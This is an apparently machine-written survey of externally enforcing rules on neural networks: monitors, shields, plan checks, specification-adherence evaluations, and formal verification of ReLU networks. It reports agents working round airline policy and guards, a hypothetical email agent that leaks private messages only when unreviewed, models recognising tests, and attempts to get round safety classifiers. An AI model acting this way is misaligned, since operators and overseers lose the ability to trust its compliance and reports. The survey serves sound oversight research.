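# Specifying and enforcing the behaviour of neural networks from outside

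## What it means to constrain a neural network from outside

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts using examples, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Neural networks recognise images, steer vehicles and, as large language models, hold conversations and operate other software. Training makes the desired behaviour more likely, but does not prove that a network will follow a particular rule on an input that was not in its training examples. Some researchers and engineers therefore write the rule down precisely and use conventional software around the network to enforce it, such as a program that inspects each output or a backup controller that takes over in dangerous situations.

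The trained network is then the neural component of a larger system. The symbolic parts around it consist of explicit rules, logic or program code with a defined meaning. A system that combines the two is called neurosymbolic, although Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, reserve the word for systems whose symbolic part is directly involved in training or in producing answers. Their definition excludes a language model that only looks up documents.

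For example, the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which a language model serves simulated customers, forbids the model from cancelling a reservation if the passenger has already flown any part of it. The model acts through tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that ordinary software carries out, such as looking up or cancelling a reservation. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark with a similar airline agent, words the rule as "The agent can only cancel the whole trip that is not flown." The booking software does not block forbidden cancellations, and *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that the policy document warns of this twice.

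The rule therefore has to go somewhere else, and there are at least six options. Developers could put it in the training data, by further training the model on conversations in which an agent checks the flight status and declines. They could state it in the prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, as the benchmark does. They could penalize violations during training, so that every forbidden cancellation lowers the model's score. They could enforce it at the output layer, where the model produces its text piece by piece. Agent-C, the system described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), inspects a tool call while the model is generating it and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule. They could place a check between the model and the booking software that refuses the cancellation and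 returns an error message. Or they could make the agent write out a complete plan and have a program examine every path through it before any reservation changes, as *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) does.

### Encouraging and enforcing

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguish between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. Training examples, prompts and penalties encourage compliance but don't guarantee it. Suppose training maximises R − λV, where R measures how well the agent serves its customers, V counts forbidden cancellations and λ is the penalty for each one. Wherever a forbidden cancellation adds more than λ to R, the best-scoring behaviour includes it. With a large enough λ, the best-scoring behaviour on the training conversations includes no forbidden cancellations, but this doesn't limit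 what the network does in conversations unlike them.

Similarly, putting a rule in a prompt does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a retail policy under which refunds go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. When a simulated customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account, the model tried to send it there. Across their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed all the formal rules 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 did so 83.7% of the time, even though both had been given the policy. Using a different set of rules, He and colleagues measured 82% on airline tasks for the newer Claude Opus 4.6. A better model may score higher, but a success rate on test conversations does not establish that the model will follow the rules in the next conversation, particularly if the customer is trying to get round them.

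Enforcement, by contrast, means using a mechanism that prevents violations. The check in front of the booking software is the plainest example, because it stops a forbidden call from running no matter how the model came to propose it. Agent-C also prevents violations, but it does so while the model is generating its output. A plan check alone can let violations through, because the agent may depart from the plan once it starts work and the checking program sometimes fails to verify the whole plan. In a test by He and colleagues with GPT-5.4-mini, plan verification raised the share of airline runs without a violation from 74% to 80%. The share reached 100% only when they added a runtime monitor, which checks each step as the system runs.

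### Specifications, traces and verifiers

Someone has to state a rule as a specification before any mechanism can enforce it. A specification describes required or forbidden behaviour precisely enough to judge whether a given run satisfies or breaks it. "Treat customers fairly" is too vague as it stands, but the flown-flight rule is almost precise enough. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) turns the airline policy into several dozen rules that deny a tool call under stated conditions, with a separate block for reservations that contain a flown flight.

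A specification usually applies to a trace, which is a record of a system's actions and their results in sequence. For an airline agent, each entry holds the tool, the arguments the agent supplied and the result. The order of entries matters. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* describes an agent that asked to change the flights on a basic-economy ticket, which the policy forbids. The benchmark's reference solution includes the same change, but only after an upgrade to a higher cabin. The agent had not yet made the upgrade, so the check correctly refused the request. He and colleagues accordingly write the flown-flight rule as a logical formula over the whole trace, requiring that a status check on the same reservation has found no flown flights before any cancellation.

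A verifier is a procedure that decides whether an output, a plan, a proof or a network meets a specification. It is sound if it never accepts something that breaks the specification. A sound verifier can still reject things that meet the specification, and one that rejects everything is sound. A second language model that reads the policy and judges each proposed call is not a sound verifier, because it can accept a call that breaks the policy. When He and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as both agent and judge, 62% of airline runs stayed free of violations, compared with 58% without a judge.

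A system can keep every rule by refusing to work, so researchers need two measures. Conformance is the share of runs in which the system breaks no specification. Task success is the share of runs in which it completes the requested work, whether or not it breaks a rule. Papers use different terms for these measures, which makes their figures easy to misread. Kamath and colleagues use "utility" for the share of runs that are both complete and free of violations, whereas He and colleagues call that share "success" and use "utility" for task success.

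An agent can score well on task completion and poorly on policy conformance, or the reverse. In one airline run that He and colleagues describe, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, a workaround the policy does not allow, and then cancelled both without checking whether any flight had been flown. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the final database matched the expected result. On retail tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, every rival method the researchers tested conformed to policy in more than 90% of runs but completed fewer than half of the tasks.

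Blocking unsafe actions can also fail to increase the share of tasks that agents complete both safely and correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which a guard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents met both standards on fewer than 5% of tasks because they found other unsafe routes. This single study has not yet been replicated, and Dantas and colleagues rate most of the field's main claims at the lowest level of certainty. Still, the result is reason enough to distrust any count of blocked actions reported without a count of finished tasks.

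### What blocking can and cannot secure

The flown-flight rule has the form "never X", which makes it a safety property. Any violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable step and can't be undone afterwards, so a monitor that checks every step in advance can block the one that would break the rule. Liveness properties require that something eventually happens, such as the customer getting an answer or the refund arriving. However long a run has gone on without the refund, some continuation could still deliver it, so there is no particular step for a monitor to block. The newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property.

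Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) set out precisely which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring execution. His monitors stop the program when its next action would break the policy, and they can enforce only safety properties. Ligatti and colleagues later defined monitors that can also suppress and insert actions, as *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) recounts. These monitors can enforce some liveness properties, because they can sometimes perform the missing action themselves.

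A monitor may be unable to enforce even a rule that says something must never happen. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. For example, a rule might say that no flight may depart while a cancellation request for it is open. The booking system can record the departure, but a monitor on the customer-service agent cannot stop the aircraft from leaving.

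For an agent that handles one task at a time, "eventually" means "before the run ends", so a program can at least detect when a required action never happened. He and colleagues tested such a rule on file-handling tasks, requiring the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor can block a write that lacks an earlier read, but it cannot force a later read. Even if it refused to let the agent finish, the agent could spend its remaining steps on something else. They therefore verify in advance that every path by which the plan can succeed includes the read, then check for unmet obligations when the task ends.

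### What a guarantee covers

Here, a guarantee is a proved claim that a specification holds whenever certain assumptions hold. Both the specification and the assumptions limit what is guaranteed. Marra and colleagues point out that a system can provably satisfy its formal specification and still fail to do what the user intended, if the specification does not capture the intention or the system's symbols do not mean what the user thinks they mean.

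The airline rule shows how this can happen. The formula of He and colleagues requires an earlier status check that found no flown flights. Suppose the agent runs the check at nine o'clock, the flight leaves at ten, and the agent cancels at eleven. The trace satisfies the formula even though the agent has cancelled a trip already under way. Checking the current database when the agent cancels would catch this, unless the database has not yet recorded the departure.

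He and colleagues list such assumptions openly. Their proofs about plans hold only if each tool behaves as its written description states, and the monitor stops the run when it catches a tool returning a result that contradicts the description. While auditing the results, they also corrected rules in their specifications that they had encoded wrongly and added others they had missed, so the figure of 100% conformance refers to the final formulas.

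The assumptions matter more for physical systems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot arm for removing space debris whose developers formalised 20 requirements and checked them with proofs and runtime monitors. The monitors caught the faults the developers injected. The experiments also exposed requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation but ran into the limits of the real hardware. A proof about the consequences of an action needs a world model, an explicit description of how the environment responds, and the proof is only as good as that description. The Guaranteed Safe AI research agenda rests on the hope that people can build good enough world models.

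### The assurance spectrum

Enforcing a requirement and encouraging it are two of several options. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) arranges systems along a spectrum of assurances (RAIL stands for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning). At one end are networks that developers train with no stated requirements, so any evidence of good behaviour has to come from outside validation afterwards. At the other end are networks that satisfy a requirement by construction. For instance, an architecture can guarantee that rotating the input molecule rotates the predicted forces in the same way, whatever the network's weights.

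Between the ends, Chiatti and colleagues place methods that use requirements as soft or hard constraints during learning, usually by translating a logical rule into a smooth function that training can optimise. They also include a "shield layer", which assigns zero probability to outputs that would violate a constraint and can, for example, hold a language model to a fixed grammar. Elsewhere, "shield" more often means a runtime monitor, computed from a model of the environment, that blocks or replaces actions after which safety could no longer be ensured. Outputs can also be verified after training. A network that predicts missing facts in a database gives only soft assurances that its predictions follow the database's rules, but a program can delete those that don't.

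The spectrum shows that calling a system "neurosymbolic" does not establish how strong its guarantees are, but it is limited as a measure. Chiatti and colleagues call their treatment only qualitative and ask for operational criteria and metrics. A system's position on the spectrum also does not show how much the requirement covers. A network with rotation built in is at the strong end for rotation but has no assurance about anything else. If an airline agent sits behind a sound check, the language model itself carries no guarantee, but the system as a whole cannot issue the forbidden cancellation.

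### How the field developed

Most of these structures are older than language models. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for control software, in which a simple, well-understood controller takes over when a more complex one brings the machine close to danger. By 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues could prove properties of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes how researchers in runtime enforcement had by then found ways to build shields automatically from safety properties. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, adopted these shields to block unsafe exploration. Mättas and colleagues trace attempts to combine symbolic and neural methods to the late 1980s. DARPA, the US defence research agency, later funded the Assured Autonomy programme,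 which included an underwater inspection vehicle with verified sonar-reading networks and runtime monitors. It then funded ANSR, a programme specifically on neurosymbolic methods. Monitors for language-model agents are the newest branch. Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026, consider runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing rules on such agents, though its guarantees so far cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

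## Why training alone may not make a network keep a rule

Monitors, checkers and backup controllers take work to build and sometimes block useful actions, so few people would bother with them if training could produce a network that kept a rule in every situation. Researchers have argued that training can't do this, or that nobody could know when it had. Their arguments vary a good deal in strength, and anyone making them has to account for the fact that newer language models follow written rules better than older ones.

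### How well models follow written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Claude's Constitution are long published documents that describe how each company's models should behave. Many of their clauses are not strict specifications, because two careful readers could disagree about whether a response complies. Researchers therefore usually have a language model judge compliance, and their figures depend partly on which model they choose.

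In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response using the Model Spec and a short note on what compliance meant in that conversation.

| Model | Reasons before answering | Compliant responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 72% |
| o3 | Yes | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | No | 82% |
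| GPT-5 Thinking | Yes | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | No | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Yes | 87% |

The score rose 17 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, and no later model has scored higher. Some of the rise is to be expected because OpenAI revised the document after training the older models. The prompts are everyday text requests that involve no tools or attempts to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe did not weight the prompts by importance, so the last row does not mean that GPT-5.4 Thinking breaks a serious rule in 13% of conversations.

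Outside researchers have run similar audits. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers. For the three developers with a published document, it measured how often a model satisfied its own developer's document, with that same model as judge. The rates were 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Google's document was a set of rules for an older system, Sparrow, and it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's current models. The researchers chose prompts likely to produce both good and bad responses, so these rates don't estimate how often the models break rules in ordinary use.

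Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, separately tested the rules that the documents word as hard constraints. For each rule they wrote a direct request, an embedded scenario, a boundary case and an adversarial prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke Anthropic's hard constraints on none of 88 prompts and a Claude Sonnet model broke them on 3 of 87, while GPT-4o broke OpenAI's on 58 of 160. Because GPT-4o is an old model, they also ran the newer GPT-5.5 on a matched part of the test. There, GPT-5.5 broke OpenAI's hard constraints on 31.7% of prompts, GPT-4o on 41.5%, and the two Claude models on 22.0% and 23.2%. Much of the gap between the companies therefore comes from OpenAI's document being harder to satisfy.

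These violation rates are uncertain. GPT-4o's rate on hard constraints was 22.5%, 35.0% or 42.5%, depending on which of three judges was used, although the ranking of the models barely changed. Rhodes and Singer's method also tends to remove the qualifiers from a rule, which inflates the count of violations.

Reported adherence has improved fairly consistently. Anthropic's own audits found that Claude Sonnet 5 adheres to its constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 did, and that Claude Opus 5's adherence is particularly high, according to that model's *System Card* (2026). Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that many clauses have no clearly matching test, that tests can miss what happens in very long conversations, and that the difference between 95% and 98% adherence may not mean much. Better tests would fix some of these problems, but the next argument is that no behavioural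 test could establish what an operator most wants to know.

### What scored behaviour cannot settle

In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) imagine an email agent whose rules forbid it to disclose the contents of private messages. One version never forwards any. Another forwards none while someone reviews its traffic, but once the review stops, it forwards a few to restart a stalled negotiation. Suppose developers train both by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights towards behaviour that scores well. If they score only episodes that take place under review, the two versions earn the same scores.

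Baum and colleagues state this generally. An episode is scored if behaviour in it has consequences for the model, through a change to its weights, a test verdict or a decision about releasing it. A policy maps the agent's internal state to its next action. Let L be a training objective that depends only on behaviour in scored episodes. They show that if two policies produce the same distribution of trajectories across the scored episodes, L has the same value for both. This follows from the definitions, because behaviour in unscored episodes does not affect L.

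In a real network, the same weights produce behaviour in both scored and unscored episodes, so training on one changes the other. Their further claim that the parameters governing unscored behaviour receive no training signal is therefore too strong. But developers get no feedback on whether the change in unscored behaviour was the one they wanted. That change depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a particular architecture, optimiser and earlier training to settle on one of the many solutions that fit the data equally well.

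The Observation would hold even for a system that was always scored. Baum and colleagues need two further assumptions to show that it creates a safety problem. The first is that deployment includes unscored episodes, which is likely because scoring everything an agent does would cost too much and people buy autonomous agents partly to avoid watching them. The second is that the policy can predict, better than chance, which episodes are unscored. Experimenters have found models that recognise tests better than chance and some that behave differently when they do, though this varies widely between models.

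Baum and colleagues argue that disguising tests as ordinary use may not solve the problem, because a disguised test is still a scored episode. Disguise enlarges the set of situations in which the agent complies, but the agent can again learn to condition its compliance on whatever still distinguishes scored episodes from unscored ones. For the same reason, Baum and colleagues resist calling the problem one of unfamiliar inputs. Developers can normally fix that by collecting more varied data, but here they want to learn about unscored episodes, and collecting and scoring data from an episode makes it a scored one.

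Their answer is less convincing against random audits. Suppose the developer logs all the email agent's conversations and, after they have ended, randomly draws one in a hundred for scoring. Nothing the agent can access during a conversation predicts the draw. The second assumption then fails for logged traffic, and an agent that complies only when scoring is likely has to treat all hundred conversations the same way. The audit still depends on the reviewer recognising a violation in the log and on the log being complete. An agent that picks its own tools and channels can partly decide what gets recorded, a difference from chat systems that Baum and colleagues stress. How widely their argument applies in practice seems to depend on how much of the record the developer controls.

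Baum and colleagues also argue that repeated rounds of training select for models in which nobody detects a violation. Developers release a model, discover failures, add those failures to the tests and retrain, which removes the violations that somebody caught and leaves the rest. They use an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which a sieve lets only small balls through. If the small balls happen to be green, green balls come out, although the sieve does not sort by colour. Baum and colleagues accept that training may well produce compliant models in the same way, without selecting for compliance itself.

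### Reasons the compliance might be real

A model may keep a rule even if nobody can certify from its behaviour that it does. An agent that always kept messages private would leave the same record as one that kept them private only under review.

Inductive bias might well favour a network that keeps the rule whether or not it is being watched. Baum and colleagues note that a bias towards simple solutions favours this policy, because the network never has to check whether anyone is watching. But a bias towards reusing abilities from earlier training favours keeping the rule only when watched, because the model is already sensitive to context. They don't take a side, and say their argument doesn't depend on which policy is favoured.

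That is fair for certification. But someone deciding whether to deploy the email agent usually needs a probability rather than a certificate, and that probability depends heavily on the direction of the bias. If training usually favours simple solutions, a long clean record is decent evidence that the agent will keep the rule. Baum and colleagues nonetheless recommend presuming that measured gains in compliance are only gains in passing tests until someone rules this out. The Observation can't support that presumption by itself, because behaviour that cannot distinguish the two policies cannot count in favour of the conditional one either. The presumption therefore has to rest on the claim about repeated training and on the experimental record, which is mixed.

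Evidence might also come from inside the network. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity, often with a probe, a small classifier that tries to read some property off that activity. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes analyses of this sort in its discussion of how far to trust its own alignment tests. Baum and colleagues raise several cautions:

- If researchers label a probe's training examples by observed behaviour, the probe inherits the gap in that behaviour.
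- If developers then penalise whatever the probe detects, it becomes one more test for the model to pass.
- Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by deliberately building models that comply only under observation, but they must then assume that naturally occurring cases look similar inside.

These are good reasons to withhold a certificate, but the evidence still has some value. A proof about the weights, where feasible, would cover both scored and unscored inputs.

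Another reply is that a model can read rules at run time, so it need not learn every rule through scores. Developers can change its behaviour by editing a written policy, without retraining it. Baum and colleagues respond that training by scores also shaped how the model reacts to written rules. One model might treat the text as binding and another might follow it as a clue to what earns reward, and the two would look alike on every scored episode.

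This is right about certainty, but having the model read a rule still makes a practical difference, because a rule that an airline adds this morning needs no training examples. The model only has to generally follow the rules in its prompt. There is plenty of evidence on whether it does, including failures, such as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the PayPal refund even though the refund policy was in its prompt.

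### Why a learned guard inherits the problem

Baum and colleagues conclude that, for the most important prohibitions, developers should make violations impossible instead of training the agent not to commit them. If the email software blocks messages to outside addresses, it doesn't matter whether the agent believes anyone is watching.

They insist that this guard should not itself be a language model or a trained classifier. Like the agent, a learned guard is trained on only a finite set of examples, so its performance on other inputs is unknown. A capable agent can also model the guard and find out what gets past it. For instance, a classifier trained on forwarded messages might miss the same information reworded in a calendar invitation. If developers train the agent against the guard, training also selects for passing the guard.

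Baum and colleagues instead propose a symbolic core that developers can verify, with learned components only where the system has to interpret the outside world. One such component might decide whether a text contains private information. Its developers would train it to label texts correctly rather than to complete negotiations, so it would gain nothing by behaving differently when unobserved, and its mistakes should be ordinary and undirected. They admit that the agent can still search for the component's blind spots.

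This leaves much of the difficulty in the email example unresolved, because software can read a recipient's address exactly but has no exact test for "private content". The symbolic core is most useful for rules about things that software can read directly, and Baum and colleagues leave norms that need case-by-case interpretation to human oversight. Learned guards can still be useful, because a guard that catches most violations lowers the violation rate, even though its record can't support a guarantee.

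### Strengths without an order

Another argument is that a trained network may be unable to store which duty overrides which. A therapist, for example, has a duty to keep a patient's disclosures private and a duty to act on a foreseeable risk of serious harm. When the two conflict, the therapist can judge that the second overrides the first and explain why. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) argue that current AI systems compress such duties, together with the task itself, into one policy. They call this the flattening problem. Baum and colleagues, who share two authors with that paper, make the stronger claim that a trained function records how strongly each consideration counts but never which one overrides another.

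Suppose the training score deducts 3 points for each breach of privacy and 10 for failing to report a danger. Reporting scores higher than staying silent if it exposes one person's details, but lower if it exposes four people's, because the deduction is then 12 points. If reporting strictly took priority over privacy, the network would have to report the danger no matter how many people's details it exposed.

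The argument is weak, however, as a claim about what networks can do. If a report can never expose more than n people, any deduction above 3n for failing to report reproduces the strict order exactly. A policy is only a mapping from situations to actions, so a large network could in principle compute the same mapping as a priority order. Baum and colleagues accept that something inside a network may come to track a norm, but they regard it as a correlate that training happened to fit to the scored record.

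Tests suggest that models do learn to rank some instructions above others. Under the Model Spec, a developer's instruction normally prevails over a user's. In one of Guo and Wolfe's test conversations, the developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku no matter what, and the user asks for three, so a compliant model replies with one. Newer OpenAI models handle such conflicts better than GPT-4o did.

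Anthropic found that, in scenarios that set helpfulness against avoiding harm, models refused more often when there was a risk of child grooming than they did overall. This result is hard to interpret because either a strict priority for protecting children or a very large weight on it would produce the same pattern.

The flattening argument is stronger as a complaint about access. Jahn and colleagues list four consequences: people cannot inspect the grounds of a decision, norms that are only implicit tend to fail in new situations, those affected have no stated rule to challenge, and anyone verifying the system has to examine the whole policy at once. All but the second would hold even if the network behaved exactly as though it had an order of priority. The second is an empirical claim that they argue for but do not test. GRACE, the architecture they propose, keeps the norms and their ranking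 in a separate symbolic module. So far it has proof-of-concept implementations but no full evaluation.

Writing norms down doesn't settle which one takes priority either. Under one clause that Ahmed and colleagues tested, the assistant should try to prevent imminent physical harm, but should also offer only generic advice and a disclaimer about its lack of expertise. The judges marked models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording, which let the judges apply the clause literally, against its purpose. When a rule is written down, though, people can find such a conflict and resolve it.

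### How small error rates accumulate

If an agent keeps a rule with probability p on each action, and the actions are independent, the probability that it completes n actions without breaking the rule is pⁿ. An agent that keeps the rule 99.9% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 actions without breaking it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To raise that chance to 99%, the agent could break the rule only about once in 100,000 actions.

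Published rates of rule-breaking for recent models are low, but agents take many actions. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5, it caught attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and completions were independent, there would be a 90% chance of no such attempt in 1,000 completions and a 37% chance of none in 10,000. The 0.01% figure is an upper bound only on the attempts that monitoring caught, so it excludes any that were missed.

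Errors are probably not independent, though. The same weights produce every action, so a model that misreads a rule once will probably misread it again in similar circumstances. Rhodes and Singer's results show this kind of clustering. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's hard constraints on 36.2% of prompts. With four prompts per rule, it would have broken about 83% of the rules at least once if its errors were independent (1 − 0.638⁴), but it broke 70.7%. Errors can also cluster within a run. Chiatti and colleagues note that when a language model picks the wrong tool or misreads a result early on, the mistake may lead to more errors in later steps.

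If violations are not independent, we can infer little about whole runs from 99.9% adherence per action. If every run of 1,000 actions contained exactly one violation, no run would be clean. If all the violations fell in one run out of every thousand, 99.9% of runs would be clean, and every action in the remaining run would be a violation. Both cases average one violation per 1,000 actions. Clustering therefore makes a clean run more likely than it would be if violations were independent, but it also makes some runs very bad.

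A model's average violation rate may not apply to a particular operator. An airline whose customers often make a kind of request that its model misjudges will see violations far more often than the average, and a customer who discovers the weakness can exploit it repeatedly. In Rhodes and Singer's tests, GPT-4o's compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.213 lower for adversarial requests than for direct ones, while the two Claude models' scores held steady.

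The calculation does show that a rate that looks excellent for one action can be poor over a long deployment. How much that matters depends on the harm. A slightly preachy refusal once in a thousand actions is a nuisance, but an irreversible cancellation or payment at the same rate may well justify adding a check. Errors in checks also cluster, because a wrongly written rule gives the wrong answer every time the same case comes up, but a programmer who finds the mistake can correct it for all later runs.

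### Interference in learned memory

The most ambitious of these arguments relies on a theorem about memory. *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that organise what they store by meaning. Such a system represents each item as a vector, a list of numbers, with related items close together, and retrieves every item that scores above a threshold for a given query. Closeness lets the system find relevant items that share no words with the query, but it also makes related items compete.

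Barman and colleagues prove their results for systems in which, among other conditions, the score rises with the inner product of the query and the item, and meanings vary in only a limited number of directions. One result is that these systems forget items as new ones arrive. The probability of still retrieving an item correctly is exp(−μΛ), where Λ is the expected number of new items and μ is the share of them close enough to compete with it. This probability falls to zero as Λ grows without limit.

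Another result shows when a system will falsely recall an item that was never on the list it studied. Suppose the threshold is τ, every studied item scores at least τ + m, and the new item's vector lies within a distance δ of some weighted average of the studied vectors. Because the score is linear, that average also scores at least τ + m. If the query vector has length one, the new item scores at most δ below the average, so the system wrongly accepts it whenever δ is smaller than m. If δ is zero, any threshold that accepts the whole list also accepts the new item.

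The researchers tested this with a standard memory experiment that uses 24 lists of related words, each missing an obvious word such as "sleep". A vector database falsely recognised 58% of the missing words. Keyword search recognised none of them and forgot nothing, but it agreed with search by meaning on only 15.5% of queries. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model with the word list in its prompt, also made no false identifications.

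Qwen did worse when the knowledge was held only in its weights. It correctly answered every question about facts with fewer than 50 close neighbours in Wikipedia, but only 11% of questions about facts with more than 1,000. This is a correlation across questions in one small model, so something other than the number of neighbours may explain part of the drop.

The paper doesn't support the two large conclusions that Chiatti and colleagues draw from it: that fully reliable inference will need explicit symbolic reasoning as well as the implicit kind, and that symbolic methods of assurance will remain essential. The theorem is about retrieving items from memory, not about whether an agent obeys a rule it has correctly retrieved. The forgetting result needs an endless supply of competing items, which a rulebook of fixed length doesn't provide. Barman and colleagues, who declare a financial interest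 in Dynamis Labs, also say that their theorem establishes that interference exists but not how large it is. The error rate could therefore be above zero but too small to matter.

They also exempt any system with an external symbolic verifier or an exact record of what it stored, and they attribute Qwen's perfect score to its access to the literal words in its prompt. By that reasoning, a language model with the airline's policy in its prompt also has an exact record. Their companion paper, *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), describes the relation between confusing related concepts and generalising across them as "a tradeoff frontier, not a strict impossibility". It suggests that source attribution or explicit verification could reduce false recall while keeping much of the benefit.

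The paper gives some reason to worry about rules that exist only in a network's weights. An agent that learned a long fare manual through training might confuse the conditions of neighbouring ticket types, and a larger model might do the same. Keeping the exact text where the agent or a checker can consult it removes this source of error, and a prompt is enough for that.

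## Proving properties of the network itself

Neural network verification uses a program to analyse a network's fixed weights and prove what the network will do on every input in a given range, whereas tests only check a sample of inputs. If a network were proven to follow a rule, it would need no monitor or backup controller to enforce that rule, and the proof would also cover unscored episodes.

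*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) gives the standard form of the verification problem. Let N be the network, P a condition on its input x, and Q a condition that describes the forbidden outputs. The verifier must determine whether any x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). If no x does, the network never produces a forbidden output when P holds. Any x that does is a counterexample, which developers can run through the network to see the failure.

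The most common property is robustness. P covers every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount ε, and Q covers every label except the one the network gives the photograph. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) also describes a fairness property, which compares two runs of the same network. P requires the two inputs to be identical except for a sensitive feature such as sex, and Q holds if the outputs differ.

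### Bounding and splitting

Most of the networks that verifiers can handle consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. It is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. Once we fix which units are active, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to reason about.

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

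- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the specification requires that y never exceed 1.5, so Q is y > 1.5. The method that needs the least computation is to propagate intervals through the network. Both x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₁ − x₂ lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the specification because it treats h₁ and h₂ as if both could reach 1 on the same input, but h₁ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ only when x₂ is 0.

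Splitting on which units are active gives the exact answer:

| Active units | Formula for y | Largest value of y |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| h₁ only | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| h₂ only | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 1, and the specification holds. Branch and bound can prove this with less work by first trying a bound that is quick to compute, then splitting only where that bound fails. If h₁ is inactive, y equals h₂, and its interval bound is at most 1. If h₁ is active, the interval bound on y is 2, so the verifier splits again on h₂. It examines three cases instead of four, and the saving can be very large in a large network.

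Tighter bounds reduce the splitting further. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, bounds each unit with straight lines instead of fixed intervals, so it keeps track of how the unit depends on the inputs. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The x₂ terms cancel, leaving y ≤ x₁ + 0.5. Since x₁ is at most 1, this proves y ≤ 1.5 without any splitting. The bound is too loose to prove y ≤ 1.2, which is also true.

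### Why exact verification is hard

If k units could each be active or inactive, they have up to 2ᵏ possible patterns, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Corsi and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that settles every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

For a fixed pattern of active units, the network is linear, so a standard linear-programming routine can check whether any allowed input produces that pattern and breaks the rule.

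For the other half, we can turn any puzzle in true-or-false logic into a network. Each input is between 0 and 1 and stands for a statement. For a clause that requires at least one of a, b and c to be true, we add the term ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is zero only when a + b + c is at least 1. (If the clause contains "not a", we replace a with 1 − a.) For each statement, we also add a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1. The network outputs the sum of these terms. No term is negative, so the output can reach zero only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the output reaches zero would solve every such puzzle quickly.

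This result is about the worst case. In a trained network, many units stay either active or inactive across the whole range that P allows, and the verifier doesn't need to split on those. But the result means we shouldn't expect a cleverer algorithm to remove the difficulty altogether.

### From aircraft advice to image classifiers

*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, traces today's specialised solvers to Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues used in 2017 to verify the aircraft-collision networks. Reluplex adapted the simplex method for linear programming to split a ReLU into cases only when necessary. The networks came from ACAS Xu, an advisory system that uses 45 of them. Each has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading and the two speeds. One property was that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other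 aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. ACAS Xu suits verification unusually well because every input is a physical quantity and aviation experts can state the rules as ranges of numbers.

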